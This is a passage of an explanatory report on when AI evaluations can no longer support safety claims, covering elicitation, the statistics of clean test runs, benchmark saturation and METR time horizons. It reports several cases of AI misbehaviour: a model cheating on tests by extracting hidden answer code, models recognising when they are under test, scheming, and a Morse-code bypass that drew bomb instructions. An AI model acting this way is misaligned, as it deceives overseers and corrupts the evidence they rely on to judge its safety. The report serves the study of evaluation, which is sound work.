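# Regulatory thresholds for when AI evaluations can no longer show that a system is safe

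## What regulators ask of AI evaluations, and how evaluations fail them

An AI evaluation is a structured test whose result serves as evidence about what an AI system can do or how it behaves. Developers run evaluations before they release a model, government institutes and independent organisations run their own, and regulators read the results. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with advice from nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations, reports that companies and governments base highly consequential release decisions partly on these tests, and that reliable testing before release has become harder. Regulators therefore need to know when test results stop being good evidence of safety. They may want to write that point into law as a threshold, which triggers a duty or a ban when a system crosses it.

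An invented case shows what the tests look like. A health ministry wants a language model to answer the public's questions about medicines, with permission to look things up in patients' files. Before signing a contract, it hires testers. They ask the model 500 questions with known answers and count the correct replies. They spend two weeks trying to get it to explain how to make a nerve agent. Then they install it on a copy of the records system filled with imaginary patients, give it ordinary work, and check whether it opens files it doesn't need for that work.

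The 500 questions and the nerve-agent sessions are capability evaluations, which test what a system can do when pushed to do its best. The dummy records system is a propensity evaluation, which tests what a system tends to do when left to choose. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) traces the distinction to a 2023 paper by Toby Shevlane and colleagues, and adds that a model's ability to complete a task reveals little about when it will attempt it. Propensities can also matter to ordinary performance. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) measures risk aversion by offering a model a choice between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. Any competent model can pick any of the three, so the choice shows a propensity rather than a capability. Across several such propensities, the paper found that systems with similar capabilities performed differently on tasks in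 predictable ways.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from observing models' outputs. In principle, an examiner could look inside a model for a capability or tendency. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) includes such internal assessments in its classification but sets them aside, because researchers don't yet understand model internals well enough to judge safety from them. Regulators therefore mostly receive records of what a model did under conditions somebody chose.

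### Ruling a danger in and ruling it out

Suppose a ministry's testers get a working nerve-agent recipe from a model on the third day. This shows that the model can produce one. If they get nothing after two weeks, the model may lack the knowledge, or the testers may have failed to draw it out. The transcripts could look the same either way.

A null result is a test run in which the harmful behaviour or capability does not appear. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) adopts a philosophical definition under which a system has a capability exactly when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". A system that succeeds in a test meets this definition, but a null result leaves the question open, because the system may have the capability without having shown it. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) similarly argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and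 cannot do* that tests can establish a lower bound on what a system can do, but not an upper bound.

Their best evidence comes from computer security. GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of a set of buffer overflows, a common kind of software flaw, on a benchmark called CyberSecEval 2. A later project gave the same model a different scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools and intermediate results. The model then exploited 71% at the first attempt and all of them when allowed several, so the original 5% was far below the upper limit of what it could do.

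Elicitation is the general name for the prompting, tools and training that testers use to bring out the most a system can do. The AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government's body for testing advanced models, lists common techniques in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*. They include prompts that break a task into steps, access to a command line or the internet, and choosing the best of several answers. The protocol cites research in which such techniques improved performance by as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model) would.

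Evaluation results also depend on how many tokens, the chunks of text that a model reads and writes, the tester lets the model use. AISI's *More compute, more capability* describes a simulated network that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours to break through. No model the institute tested could finish it with fewer than 30 million tokens. A tester who stopped at 10 million would have accurately recorded a failure but wrongly concluded that the model lacked the capability. AISI treats a score as a lower bound whenever performance is still rising when the test stops, and is working on "minimum informative budgets" that would let testers distinguish a weak model from one given too few tokens.

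However hard testers work, they can miss a harmful behaviour because they don't think of the input that triggers it. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) mentions a system that consistently gave instructions for building bombs when users asked in Morse code. The testers had not thought of Morse code, so people discovered the problem only after the system's release. The document concludes more generally that current tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour.

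Null results can be good evidence, as *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) shows. If a test is large enough that it should have found a harm occurring at a given rate, finding none is good evidence that the harm is less frequent than that. It is sometimes stronger evidence than a single observed failure would be that the harm is common. Null results are weaker evidence about rare harms, and for the claim that no procedure could make a model produce some output. One reproduced success in eliciting the output nearly refutes that claim, while a null result from ordinary testing barely raises its probability.

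Barnett and Thiergart also think evaluations can work in principle for misuse by people, provided nobody steals the model. Testers need only be better than the attackers, and they can be given advantages, such as a version of the model without its safety training. Barnett and Thiergart see no comparable solution for a system acting on its own, because it might use abilities that no human tester had managed to elicit. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that a gap in testing does not prove that the tests missed something dangerous. The regulator still doesn't know whether they did, and somebody has to decide who bears the consequences of that uncertainty.

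For some years developers could avoid the question because their models were bad at the relevant tasks. Lawrence Chan of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, said in Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* that laboratories implicitly relied on low benchmark scores to justify safety. A model that fails a biology quiz is unlikely to help much with a bioweapon. This argument weakens as scores rise. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies released models with additional safeguards after testing could not rule out meaningful help to novices developing biological weapons. Those companies could no longer make a rule-out claim, which is a claim that a system lacks a dangerous capability or tendency, but nobody had shown that their models could provide such help.

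### Evaluability

Evaluability is the degree to which available tests can show whether a stated safety claim about a system is true. A change in the claim, the system or the tests can raise or lower it.

The same team, testing the ministry's model in the same month, can evaluate one claim about it well and another hardly at all. The ministry might want to say that the model answers at least nine in ten questions of this kind correctly. A test of 500 questions can settle that quite well, if they resemble the ones the public will send. A larger computing budget may not matter much here. When AISI raised budgets on HealthBench, a healthcare benchmark, every model's score levelled off within its usual budget. The ministry might also want to say that the model cannot help anyone make a nerve agent, but two weeks of failed attempts leave that largely open.

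The same two weeks of testing would look far more convincing as evidence for the nerve-agent claim if the model were much weaker and could not balance a school chemistry equation even after further training. With the stronger model, the claim would be somewhat easier to settle if the testers could train it on chemistry themselves. The tests matter this much because, as Kaur observes, a harm rate is never a property of the model alone. It also depends on the elicitation procedure, the scoring rule, the threat the testers have in mind and how they draw their sample.

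Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *The AI Evaluability Gap*, use the word more broadly, for a system's capability to generate, maintain and renew evidence good enough for confident decisions about it. They write Conf(*D* | *E*) for the confidence, between 0 and 1, that the evidence *E* warrants a decision *D*, and τ(*D*) for the confidence that the decision requires. An evaluability gap exists when

Conf(*D* | *E*) < τ(*D*).

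The required confidence rises with the stakes. In one illustration, two hospitals use the same diagnostic model and both observe 94% accuracy. One introduced the model in a randomised order, so it can compare results with the old standard of care, and logs every time a doctor overrules it. The other let clinicians use it as they pleased and has only the accuracy figure. Only the first hospital can defend its decision to deploy the model.

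The example shows persuasively what a bare score leaves out. The framework is unfinished as a tool for regulators, though, because it prescribes no value for τ and no single way to calculate confidence. An organisation only has to set the required level beforehand. The framework also assigns confidence to decisions, whereas developers usually bring a safety regulator a claim, such as that a model gives no meaningful help with bioweapons. Starting from the claim makes it easier to ask which test would have shown it to be false.

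Evaluations lose their grip on a claim in three main ways.

- The testers run too few trials for a rare harm. If something goes wrong once in 100,000 conversations, a few thousand clean ones are what anybody would expect to see whether or not the problem exists.
- The test is too easy, or the model recognises it. David Slater of the security company Armadin told Axios, in *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026), that his firm's agents had surpassed every public cyber benchmark within four weeks, while Chicago Policy Review's *AI mishaps are warning signs we can't ignore* (2026) quotes an outside organisation that doubted it could learn much about a Claude model's alignment because the model could tell when it was under test.
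- The examiners lack the access that the claim requires. In Tech Policy Press' *AI systems are getting more powerful*, a writer who helped to assemble an evaluation team recalls that it had neither the funding nor the access to work inside and alongside the leading laboratories.

These weaknesses matter most when a claim rests on tests alone. Google DeepMind wrote a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, that one of its models could not scheme, meaning pursue hidden aims against its overseers. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) objects that the case relies almost exclusively on behavioural tests and gives no argument that such tests are enough to support so serious a claim. Engineers in older safety-critical fields would add formal analysis, operating experience and independent assessment. The objection leaves open whether the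 model could scheme.

### What a threshold decides

Thresholds in AI regulation serve different decisions, but people often argue about them as if they all served the same one. A threshold can determine who is regulated, what evidence a developer must produce (for instance, outside testing of any model that reads patients' files), or whether a system may be used at all.

A mistake has different consequences in each case. If the threshold for who is regulated is too low, some harmless developers do unnecessary paperwork, and if it is too high, a dangerous model escapes attention. A poor threshold for evidence wastes months of testing or leaves the regulator with the wrong tests. A poor threshold for use puts an unsafe system into the ministry or keeps a useful one out. A crude measure may be good enough for deciding whom to regulate but useless for deciding whether the public should rely on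 the product. For that last decision, Bengio and colleagues find no established mechanism for validating, before release, a developer's own judgement that the remaining risk is acceptable.

Most legal thresholds use a proxy, something easy to measure that stands in for what the regulator cares about. The EU AI Act, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) summarises it, presumes systemic risk in general-purpose models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. A developer can estimate this number before training begins, companies can plan around it, an official can check it against records, and a court can apply it without hearing experts on what "dangerous" means. These advantages explain why legislators keep choosing proxies.

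A proxy is not guaranteed to track the danger it stands in for. Kaur borrows a condition from medicine, where a trial may measure a surrogate such as blood pressure instead of the strokes that doctors want to prevent. The surrogate supports a claim about strokes only if it predicts them in the patients concerned. The condition applies to test scores as much as to training compute, because a test task stands in for the dangerous task. Failure on the test is reassuring only if a system would have to be able to pass it to carry out the dangerous task. *AI benchmarking* (2025), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, reviewed about 110 studies and concluded that many benchmarks fail to measure what they claim to measure. Some lack a clear definition of what they are meant to measure. Moving a legal threshold from compute to test scores therefore replaces one proxy with another,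 possibly a better one.

An evaluability threshold would be a point beyond which a regulator no longer accepts evaluation results as enough to support a safety claim. No AI law in force is known to state one explicitly, though the closest published evidence for this is indirect. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) observes that no major regulatory framework defines acceptable risk numerically or provides a technical method for verifying that a system meets such a level. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, found no universal threshold or mandatory "safety floor" in the evidence it reviewed. Such a provision probably does not exist, but this is unverified because neither paper is based on a country-by-country search of legislation.

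*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) proposes that regulators require developers to publish the assumptions behind their tests and defend them before outside experts. The main assumptions are that the testers considered every relevant route to harm, that the test tasks are a fair measure of the dangerous ones, and that elicitation was adequate. If the defence failed, development would have to stop, even if no one had found anything wrong with the model. The rule could be very restrictive because, by the proposal's own account, many of these assumptions cannot yet be well justified, and it is unclear how some of them ever could be for systems that act autonomously.

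## How many clean tests a safety claim needs

Suppose testers send a model 520 harmful requests and it handles every one safely. Its true harm rate could still be above zero, and the number of requests determines how high it could plausibly be. If the model fails on a fraction *p* of such requests and the tests are independent, its chance of passing all *n* tests is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives approximately 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After *n* clean independent tests, the 95% upper bound on the harm rate is about 3/*n*.

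For 520 prompts the bound is 0.57%, or one harmful answer in 174. A model with a higher rate would have produced a clean run less than 5% of the time. This doesn't mean that the true rate has a 95% chance of being below the bound.

For a harm that occurs once in a million uses, the rule requires about three million clean tests. A run of 520 is almost no evidence against such a flaw, since a model that had it would pass 99.95% of the time. Yet if the health ministry's model answers a million questions a month, the flaw will cause harm about once a month. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, put typical evaluation sets at hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. The same arithmetic limits what hours of failure-free operation can prove about safety-critical software.

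Developers and researchers still report test results of zero. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), who write of their own clean runs that "zero is not a rate," cite two examples in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*. The first is a study that found no misgrading by a version of OpenAI's o4-mini in 2,800 runs. By the rule of three, the rate could still be as high as one in 930. The second is the system card for GPT-6 Astra, in which OpenAI reports a share of 0.0% and states that the model made no attempt to circumvent an automatic review.

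### Weighing two harm rates against each other

An upper bound shows how bad things might be, but not how much a clean run should change a regulator's mind. Kaur calculates the size of that change in a single-author preprint from the research lab of APIsec, a security company. Kaur claims no mathematical novelty, and readers can check the arithmetic with a calculator.

The method compares two hypotheses. Under the first, the model has an unacceptable harm rate, *p*<sub>u</sub>. Under the second it has an acceptable one, *p*<sub>s</sub>, which is a fraction *r* of *p*<sub>u</sub>. Kaur mostly uses *r* = 0.5, because the improvement that safety reports most often claim is a halving of the harm rate. A clean run of *n* tests is less likely under the first hypothesis than under the second, and the ratio of the two likelihoods is

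Λ = [(1 − *p*<sub>u</sub>) / (1 − *p*<sub>s</sub>)]<sup>*n*</sup>.

Multiplying the odds before the test that the model is unacceptable by Λ gives the odds after it. If Λ is close to 1, we learn almost nothing from the test. With 520 prompts, and harm rates of one in 1,000 and one in 2,000, Λ is 0.77. Someone who first thought the two rates equally likely would still give the worse one a 44% chance.

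A regulator could require Λ to be no higher than some threshold τ (tau). A τ of 0.5 halves the odds that the model is unacceptable, and a τ of 0.1 cuts them tenfold. Taking logarithms of Λ ≤ τ and solving for *n* gives the number of clean tests required:

*n* ≥ ln τ / ln[(1 − *p*<sub>u</sub>) / (1 − *p*<sub>s</sub>)] ≈ −ln τ / [*p*<sub>u</sub>(1 − *r*)].

The approximation works for small harm rates, where ln(1 − *p*) is nearly −*p*. At a harm rate of 1%, halving the odds takes 138 prompts and cutting them tenfold takes 458. Each time the harm becomes ten times rarer, the tests must become about ten times more numerous. Kaur's figures for *r* = 0.5 are:

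| Unacceptable harm rate | Clean tests to halve the odds | To cut them tenfold | To cut them a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 138 | 458 | 915 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 138,629 | 460,514 | 921,028 |

Testers can't run unlimited tests. If *N*<sub>max</sub> is the most they can afford, substituting it for *n* and solving for the harm rate gives a boundary:

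*p*<sub>min</sub> = −ln τ / [*N*<sub>max</sub>(1 − *r*)].

A clean run within budget can meet the standard for harms more common than *p*<sub>min</sub>, but not for rarer ones, however varied the prompts. With 100,000 trials, *r* = 0.5 and τ = 0.5, *p*<sub>min</sub> is about 1.4 in 100,000. If a regulator wanted the odds cut a hundredfold on the same budget, *p*<sub>min</sub> would be 9.2 in 100,000. Kaur calls the most that a single result can shift belief within a fixed budget the evidential ceiling. Rescoring or repackaging the results afterwards can't raise it.

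The choice of *r* matters less than one might expect. If the only acceptable harm rate is zero (*r* = 0), the required number of tests is about half the number at *r* = 0.5. At *r* = 0 and τ = 0.05, the formula becomes the rule of three again.

Kaur derives τ as 1/(*L* × *O*<sub>0</sub>), where *L* is how many times worse it is to release an unsafe model than to delay a safe one, and *O*<sub>0</sub> is the odds, before the test, that the model is unsafe. If a wrongful release is 100 times worse and the odds are even, τ is 0.01. If the regulator thought the model ten times as likely to be unsafe as safe, τ would fall to 0.001, and a 1% harm rate would take about 1,370 clean prompts instead of 915. Two officials who disagree about how many tests are enough can use the formula to find out whether they disagree about how much worse a wrongful release is or about how likely the model is to be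 unsafe.

### What eight test suites can show

Kaur applied these calculations to eight widely used evaluation suites, using only each suite's size and assumed harm rates. At a harm rate of 1%, a suite needs 299 prompts to keep a harmful model's chance of passing without a single failure below 5%, and seven of the eight have at least that many. At one in 1,000, such a model would pass all 520 prompts of AdvBench 59% of the time, all 313 of StrongREJECT 73% of the time, and all 2,100 questions of the largest suite, a part of SafetyBench, 12% of the time. At one in 100,000, keeping the chance of a clean pass below 5% would take 299,572 prompts, more than 140 times as many as the largest suite has.

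Kaur estimates the shortfall for rare harms at three orders of magnitude. That is about right for AdvBench if the odds must fall a hundredfold at a harm rate of one in 100,000, but it overstates the shortfall for the largest suite or for looser standards.

Showing that one model is safer than another takes more prompts. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a new version has halved a 1% harm rate, testers need about 3,679 prompts for each version. None of the eight suites has that many. The chance of detecting the improvement ranges from 15% with XSTest, which has 250 prompts, to 59% with SafetyBench. If the original harm rate is 8%, half of the suites are large enough.

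Kaur's audit compares the sizes of eight benchmarks that measure different things. XSTest's 250 safe prompts measure whether a model refuses too readily, and SafetyBench is a multiple-choice quiz, so a perfect score on either would be weak evidence of how often the model produces harmful text. Kaur acknowledges the mixture and defends it by arguing that developers cite all eight to support the same kind of claim.

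The calculations also show when a clean sheet tells us more than a single failure. Suppose exactly one of *n* outputs is harmful. That output is 1/*r* times as likely under the worse hypothesis, which raises the odds that the model is unacceptable, while the other *n* − 1 clean outputs lower them. The single failure and the clean sheet carry equal weight at what Kaur calls the crossing rate:

*p*<sub>×</sub> ≈ ln(1/*r*) / [2*n*(1 − *r*)].

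For 520 prompts and *r* = 0.5, the crossing rate is 1.33 in 1,000. Below that rate, the failure is stronger evidence than a result with no failures. Measured by the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, it is 1.7 times as strong at one in 1,000 and about 26 times as strong at one in 10,000. Above the crossing rate, a result with no failures is stronger evidence, because it is surprising when the harm should be fairly common. The crossing rate is lower for larger suites, falling to 6.9 in a million for 100,000 prompts.

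Kaur's main example of a clean sheet outweighing a failure is less striking than it looks. At a harm rate of 1%, a clean sheet carries 1.4 times as much evidence as one failure, but both results favor the safer model. A model with that rate should fail about five times in 520 prompts, and one with half the rate two or three times, so even a single failure suggests the lower rate. A failure is evidence for the higher rate, but weaker evidence than a clean sheet, only between the crossing rate, where the two carry equal weight, and twice that rate. For 520 prompts, this range is 1.33 to 2.67 in 1,000.

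### Better tests and longer tests

Adding prompts is an inefficient way to move the boundary. A null result is informative to the extent that the test is more likely to find harm in a bad model than in an acceptable one. Kaur writes *q*<sub>1</sub> for the chance that the test finds harm in a bad model and *q*<sub>0</sub> for the chance that it finds harm in an acceptable one. These replace the two harm rates in the formula for Λ, and the gap between them determines how well the test distinguishes bad models from acceptable ones.

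The ministry could hire chemists to try to extract a nerve-agent recipe from the model. Suppose they succeed in 90% of campaigns against a model that has the knowledge, and wrongly report success in 10% of campaigns against a model that doesn't. One failed campaign then divides the odds that the model has the knowledge by nine, because (1 − 0.9)/(1 − 0.1) is one ninth. A fixed list of prompts aimed at a harm rate of one in 1,000 would need about 4,400 entries to provide as much evidence. If the chemists wrongly reported success in 85% of campaigns against a model without the knowledge, five failed campaigns would provide less evidence than that single one. If they reported success 90% of the time whether or not the model had the knowledge, a failed campaign would provide no evidence.

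Developers usually publish an attack success rate, the share of attacks that a judge counts as successful. This resembles *q*<sub>1</sub> without *q*<sub>0</sub>, so a reader can't tell a discriminating test from a useless one. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes a further problem with comparing these rates. In its example, one attack succeeds 65% of the time and another 40%. The first is better only if both figures estimate the same thing, and published figures often don't. One team may send each request once, while another sends it several times and counts the most harmful reply. The paper likens this to comparing two-year survival under a new drug with three-year survival under the old one, a mistake that a larger sample wouldn't fix.

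Kaur's estimate that one campaign is worth 4,400 prompts also needs care. Its success rates are illustrative, and a team of experts is unlikely to distinguish a model that fails once in 1,000 requests from one that fails once in 2,000 nearly as reliably as those rates imply. The saving is plausible when the hypotheses are far apart, for example when one model has learned a synthesis and the other hasn't. Testers must also measure *q*<sub>1</sub> on a positive control, a model they know has the capability. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their testers succeed against them. The other rate, *q*<sub>0</sub>, is even harder to measure because it requires a model that everyone agrees is acceptable.

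Some researchers estimate how often rare failures occur by making them common and working backwards, rather than waiting for them to appear. Reichherzer and colleagues tried this on a model fine-tuned to write more secure code. They computed how the tuning had changed the probability of each next token, then reversed that change and continued past the original model until insecure code appeared often. They used about 1,000 labelled outputs and a scan of unlabelled ones to estimate how common the failures were at that point and how fast the rate was changing, then extrapolated back to the tuned model. Of 41 estimates, 37 fell within a factor of three of the rates the team had counted directly, some of which were only a few in 100,000. One estimate was about eight times too low, an error that would make a model look safer than it is. The method needs the token probabilities of both models,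 and the team tried it only on short pieces of code from one small model, Qwen3-8B.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, estimated the probability of events as rare as one in a billion. They altered a model's weights so that it produced the event often, then weighted each occurrence by how likely the original model was to produce the same text. For events rarer than one in ten million, in the settings that were easiest to verify, this method was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling. Their models were small (the larger had about 2.6 billion parameters), and they held the prompt fixed.

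A tester without access to the model's internal workings has fewer options. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimated how often models gave excessively long replies, using only the replies themselves and as few as 200 queries. But they generated their prompts artificially, and they warn that the resulting probabilities don't estimate how often this happens in deployment.

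Kaur says that a finding of better scaling in the rare-harm range would move the boundary. These methods don't quite provide that, because the boundary concerns clean runs and they work by collecting failures. They do show that a developer with full access to a model doesn't have to rely only on tests that found no failures. It is less clear whether a regulator could certify anything based on the results. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) objects that earlier estimators of this type don't guarantee their accuracy.

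### What the arithmetic takes for granted

All of Kaur's sample sizes assume independent trials. But people often write a few dozen templates and produce many variations of each, and a model that handles one variation safely will probably handle the others safely too. The usual correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of variations per template and ρ (rho) is the correlation between their results. With 25 variations per template and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. The 520 prompts then count as about 153 independent ones, and the upper bound on the harm rate rises from 0.57% to roughly 2%. Kaur treats this correction as a first approximation and recommends a statistical model of the clustering for the final figure.

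The same problem affects expert testing. A chemist who sends 100 messages, each based on the last reply, has run one trial, and counting them as 100 trials would greatly overstate the evidence. If a model detects the test and follows a single policy throughout, even 100,000 prompts could provide very little independent evidence.

Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reports that four of 328 prompts led to a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. The testers sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but the card counts only prompts. Readers therefore can't calculate the share of responses that were harmful, which is the rate that matters to users.

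Kaur's formulas also don't cover requests unlike the ones in the test, such as the Morse code questions that one system's testers hadn't thought of. A perfect score puts no limit on the harm rate in real use unless the test requests resemble the real ones. Kaur compared AdvBench and another suite, HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries. On a similarity score based on wording, the suites' prompts averaged 0.18 with one another but only 0.057 with the real queries. This shows that the suites don't resemble ordinary use, though they may still resemble real attacks. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

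Even forecasts designed for deployment depend on test queries resembling those that users send. Jones and colleagues estimate how likely each test query is to produce a harmful answer if someone sends it repeatedly, then use the ten riskiest queries to predict the risk across a much larger number. When they used 900 queries to predict the risk at 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were correct to within a factor of ten, but they drew both sets from the same source. A change in what users ask would undermine the forecast, as it would the rule of three.

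A third assumption is that the scoring rule stays fixed, because the judge decides what counts as harm. A stricter judge that also flags borderline answers will record a higher harm rate for the same model, which can lift a category of harm above the boundary. This can be a legitimate way to get more information from the same tests if the borderline answers indicate the harm in question. A judge that misses harmful answers makes the model look safer than it is. If an automated judge catches only half of them, 520 apparently clean outputs support an upper bound on the harm rate of about 1.15% instead of 0.57%. Chouldechova and colleagues stress that a judge is often a highly imperfect stand-in for the standard people care about.

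Finally, somebody has to supply the harm rate. Kaur's verdicts on the eight suites depend on assumed rates, and Kaur concedes that the true rates for chemical, biological and nuclear harms are contested and largely unmeasured, so the paper can't establish which real categories lie below the boundary. A regulator can avoid most of this difficulty by setting *p*<sub>u</sub> to the highest rate it will tolerate instead of trying to measure the true rate. That choice is political, and it depends on how many people will use the system and how bad the harm is.

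### A standard computed before testing

A regulator could use this arithmetic to set the minimum evidence required for each category of harm before anyone runs a test. The ministry might accept an unhelpful answer about side effects once in 100 questions. About 300 clean tests would support that claim at 95% confidence, and any competent team could run them. It might accept dangerous advice about doses no more than once a year. At a million questions a month, that is one in 12 million, so the claim would need some 36 million clean tests. The ministry would know before signing the contract that testing alone couldn't support this claim.

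For categories like the second, Kaur proposes that developers declare that no feasible number of clean tests can certify safety, and name the other evidence they rely on. Developers would also register the categories, sampling method and decision criteria in advance, so that nobody could choose an easier claim after seeing the results.

In its 2009 guideline on product information, the European Commission tells medicine manufacturers to leave out claims that specific adverse reactions are absent, and general assurances such as "well tolerated". One example of acceptable wording instead gives a frequency of less than one case per 1,000 patients. Under a similar rule, an AI developer would report "fewer than one in 174, at 95% confidence" where it now reports that testers observed no harmful outputs.

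A required number of tests would be easy to game on its own. A developer could reach 300 tests by rewording 30 prompts ten times each, or pass them all by using a lenient judge. The regulator would have to specify what counts as one trial, where the inputs come from and who scores the answers. It would also have to require the testers to show that their procedure finds the harm in a model known to have it.

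## Tests that are too easy and models that recognise them

Running more trials helps only while a test can still separate stronger systems from weaker ones. A test's headroom is the gap between the best current score and the maximum possible score, and some well-known tests have almost none left. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of a model it released in September 2026, reports scores of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity benchmark. ExploitBench therefore can't distinguish Astra from a model that is much better at hacking, because both would score 100%.

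Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, model how a fixed test wears out. They give each item *j* a difficulty θ<sub>*j*</sub> and write *c* for the ability of the best models. The item's power to separate those models is

*d*<sub>*j*</sub> = φ(θ<sub>*j*</sub> − *c*)(1 − *z*<sub>*j*</sub>),

where φ is a curve that peaks at zero, and *z*<sub>*j*</sub> runs from 0 to 1 and rises as the item leaks into training data or developers optimise for it. An item works best when its difficulty matches the models' ability. In the simplest statistical model of examinations, an item that a model solves 98% of the time yields about a thirteenth of the information about its ability that the item would yield if the model solved it half the time. Esposito and Zhang expect fresh items to cost more and more, because few experts can write questions at the limit of what models can do. Their paper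 is mostly theory, and its data on the premium such experts command come from a single vendor.

While scores were low, laboratories relied on the argument that their models were too weak to be dangerous. They can no longer make that argument from a test once models score near its maximum, though even a perfect score on ExploitBench doesn't prove that a model could shut down a power station.

### Measuring ability by the length of a task

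METR, a non-profit evaluator, built a scale with no fixed maximum. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as how long humans typically take to do tasks that the model completes with 50% success. METR times people on each task, gives the same tasks to the model, fits a curve to the model's success rate as the tasks get longer, and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. The horizon measures difficulty by how long people take, and the model may finish much sooner.

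In practice, the scale can't measure reliably beyond the length of the longest tasks. For Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, METR reported a horizon of "at least 16 hours", with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Only five of the 228 tasks in the suite were that long, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*. With so few tasks, the estimate is imprecise. A model that solved three of the five could have a true success rate on such tasks anywhere between about 15% and 95%.

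METR (2026) ran into a different problem in June with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same agent software. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. The estimated horizon depends heavily on how the scorer treats such runs:

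| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | – |

METR considers none of these figures robust. Discarding the cheating runs left it with no data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why that interval extends to more than five years of full-time work. The 270-hour figure, which counts the cheating, is hardly a fair measure of what Sol can accomplish, because finding an answer key is a different skill from doing the work. A regulator worried about hackers might still prefer that figure, since real attackers break rules too.

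METR still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research. It relied on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That was reasonable, but the suite built to measure this kind of ability was no longer the main evidence for the conclusion.

Newer tasks have restored some room to measure improvement. METR published its latest results on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), citing a report in MIT Technology Review. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites The Information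 for the claim that models such as GPT-6 Astra now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles every 3.6 months. If those third-hand figures are right, a suite whose longest tasks take a person a working month would become too easy after two doublings, or about seven months.

Human baselines also become harder to obtain as tasks get longer, because someone has to pay an expert to spend a week on each task. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to see how much the human times affect the results. METR's calculation treats these times as exact, though some are based on a few attempts and others are rough estimates for tasks no human completed. Counting people's failed attempts raised models' horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would change a horizon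 by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a reported 20 hours could mean 9 or 46. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. This is one pseudonymous reanalysis, and it could not test whether stronger people had attempted the harder tasks. If it holds up, METR's data are much better at showing how fast models improve than at showing whether a particular model exceeds a legal threshold.

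A change of test suite can have the same effect. When METR (2026) enlarged its suite in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, although the models had not changed. Under a rule that applied at 20 hours, a 55% upward revision would bring in a model previously measured at 15 hours. Some models might not be measured at all, because METR warns on its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that its limited capacity may lead it to skip releases.

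There is also a dispute about whether horizons describe real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of internal research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam takes such figures as evidence that METR's chart badly overstates what models can do outside tests, because benchmarks favour tidy tasks with checkable answers. He is probably right about research, but the consequences for safety depend on the type of danger. A hacker usually knows whether a break-in has worked, so tidy tasks may represent hacking better than they represent choosing a research direction.

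### Faulty tasks

The simplest indicator of a test's headroom is the share of tasks that the best models solve. A regulator could refuse a test's results once that share passes, say, 90%. But a benchmark's real scale may not run from 0 to 100%.

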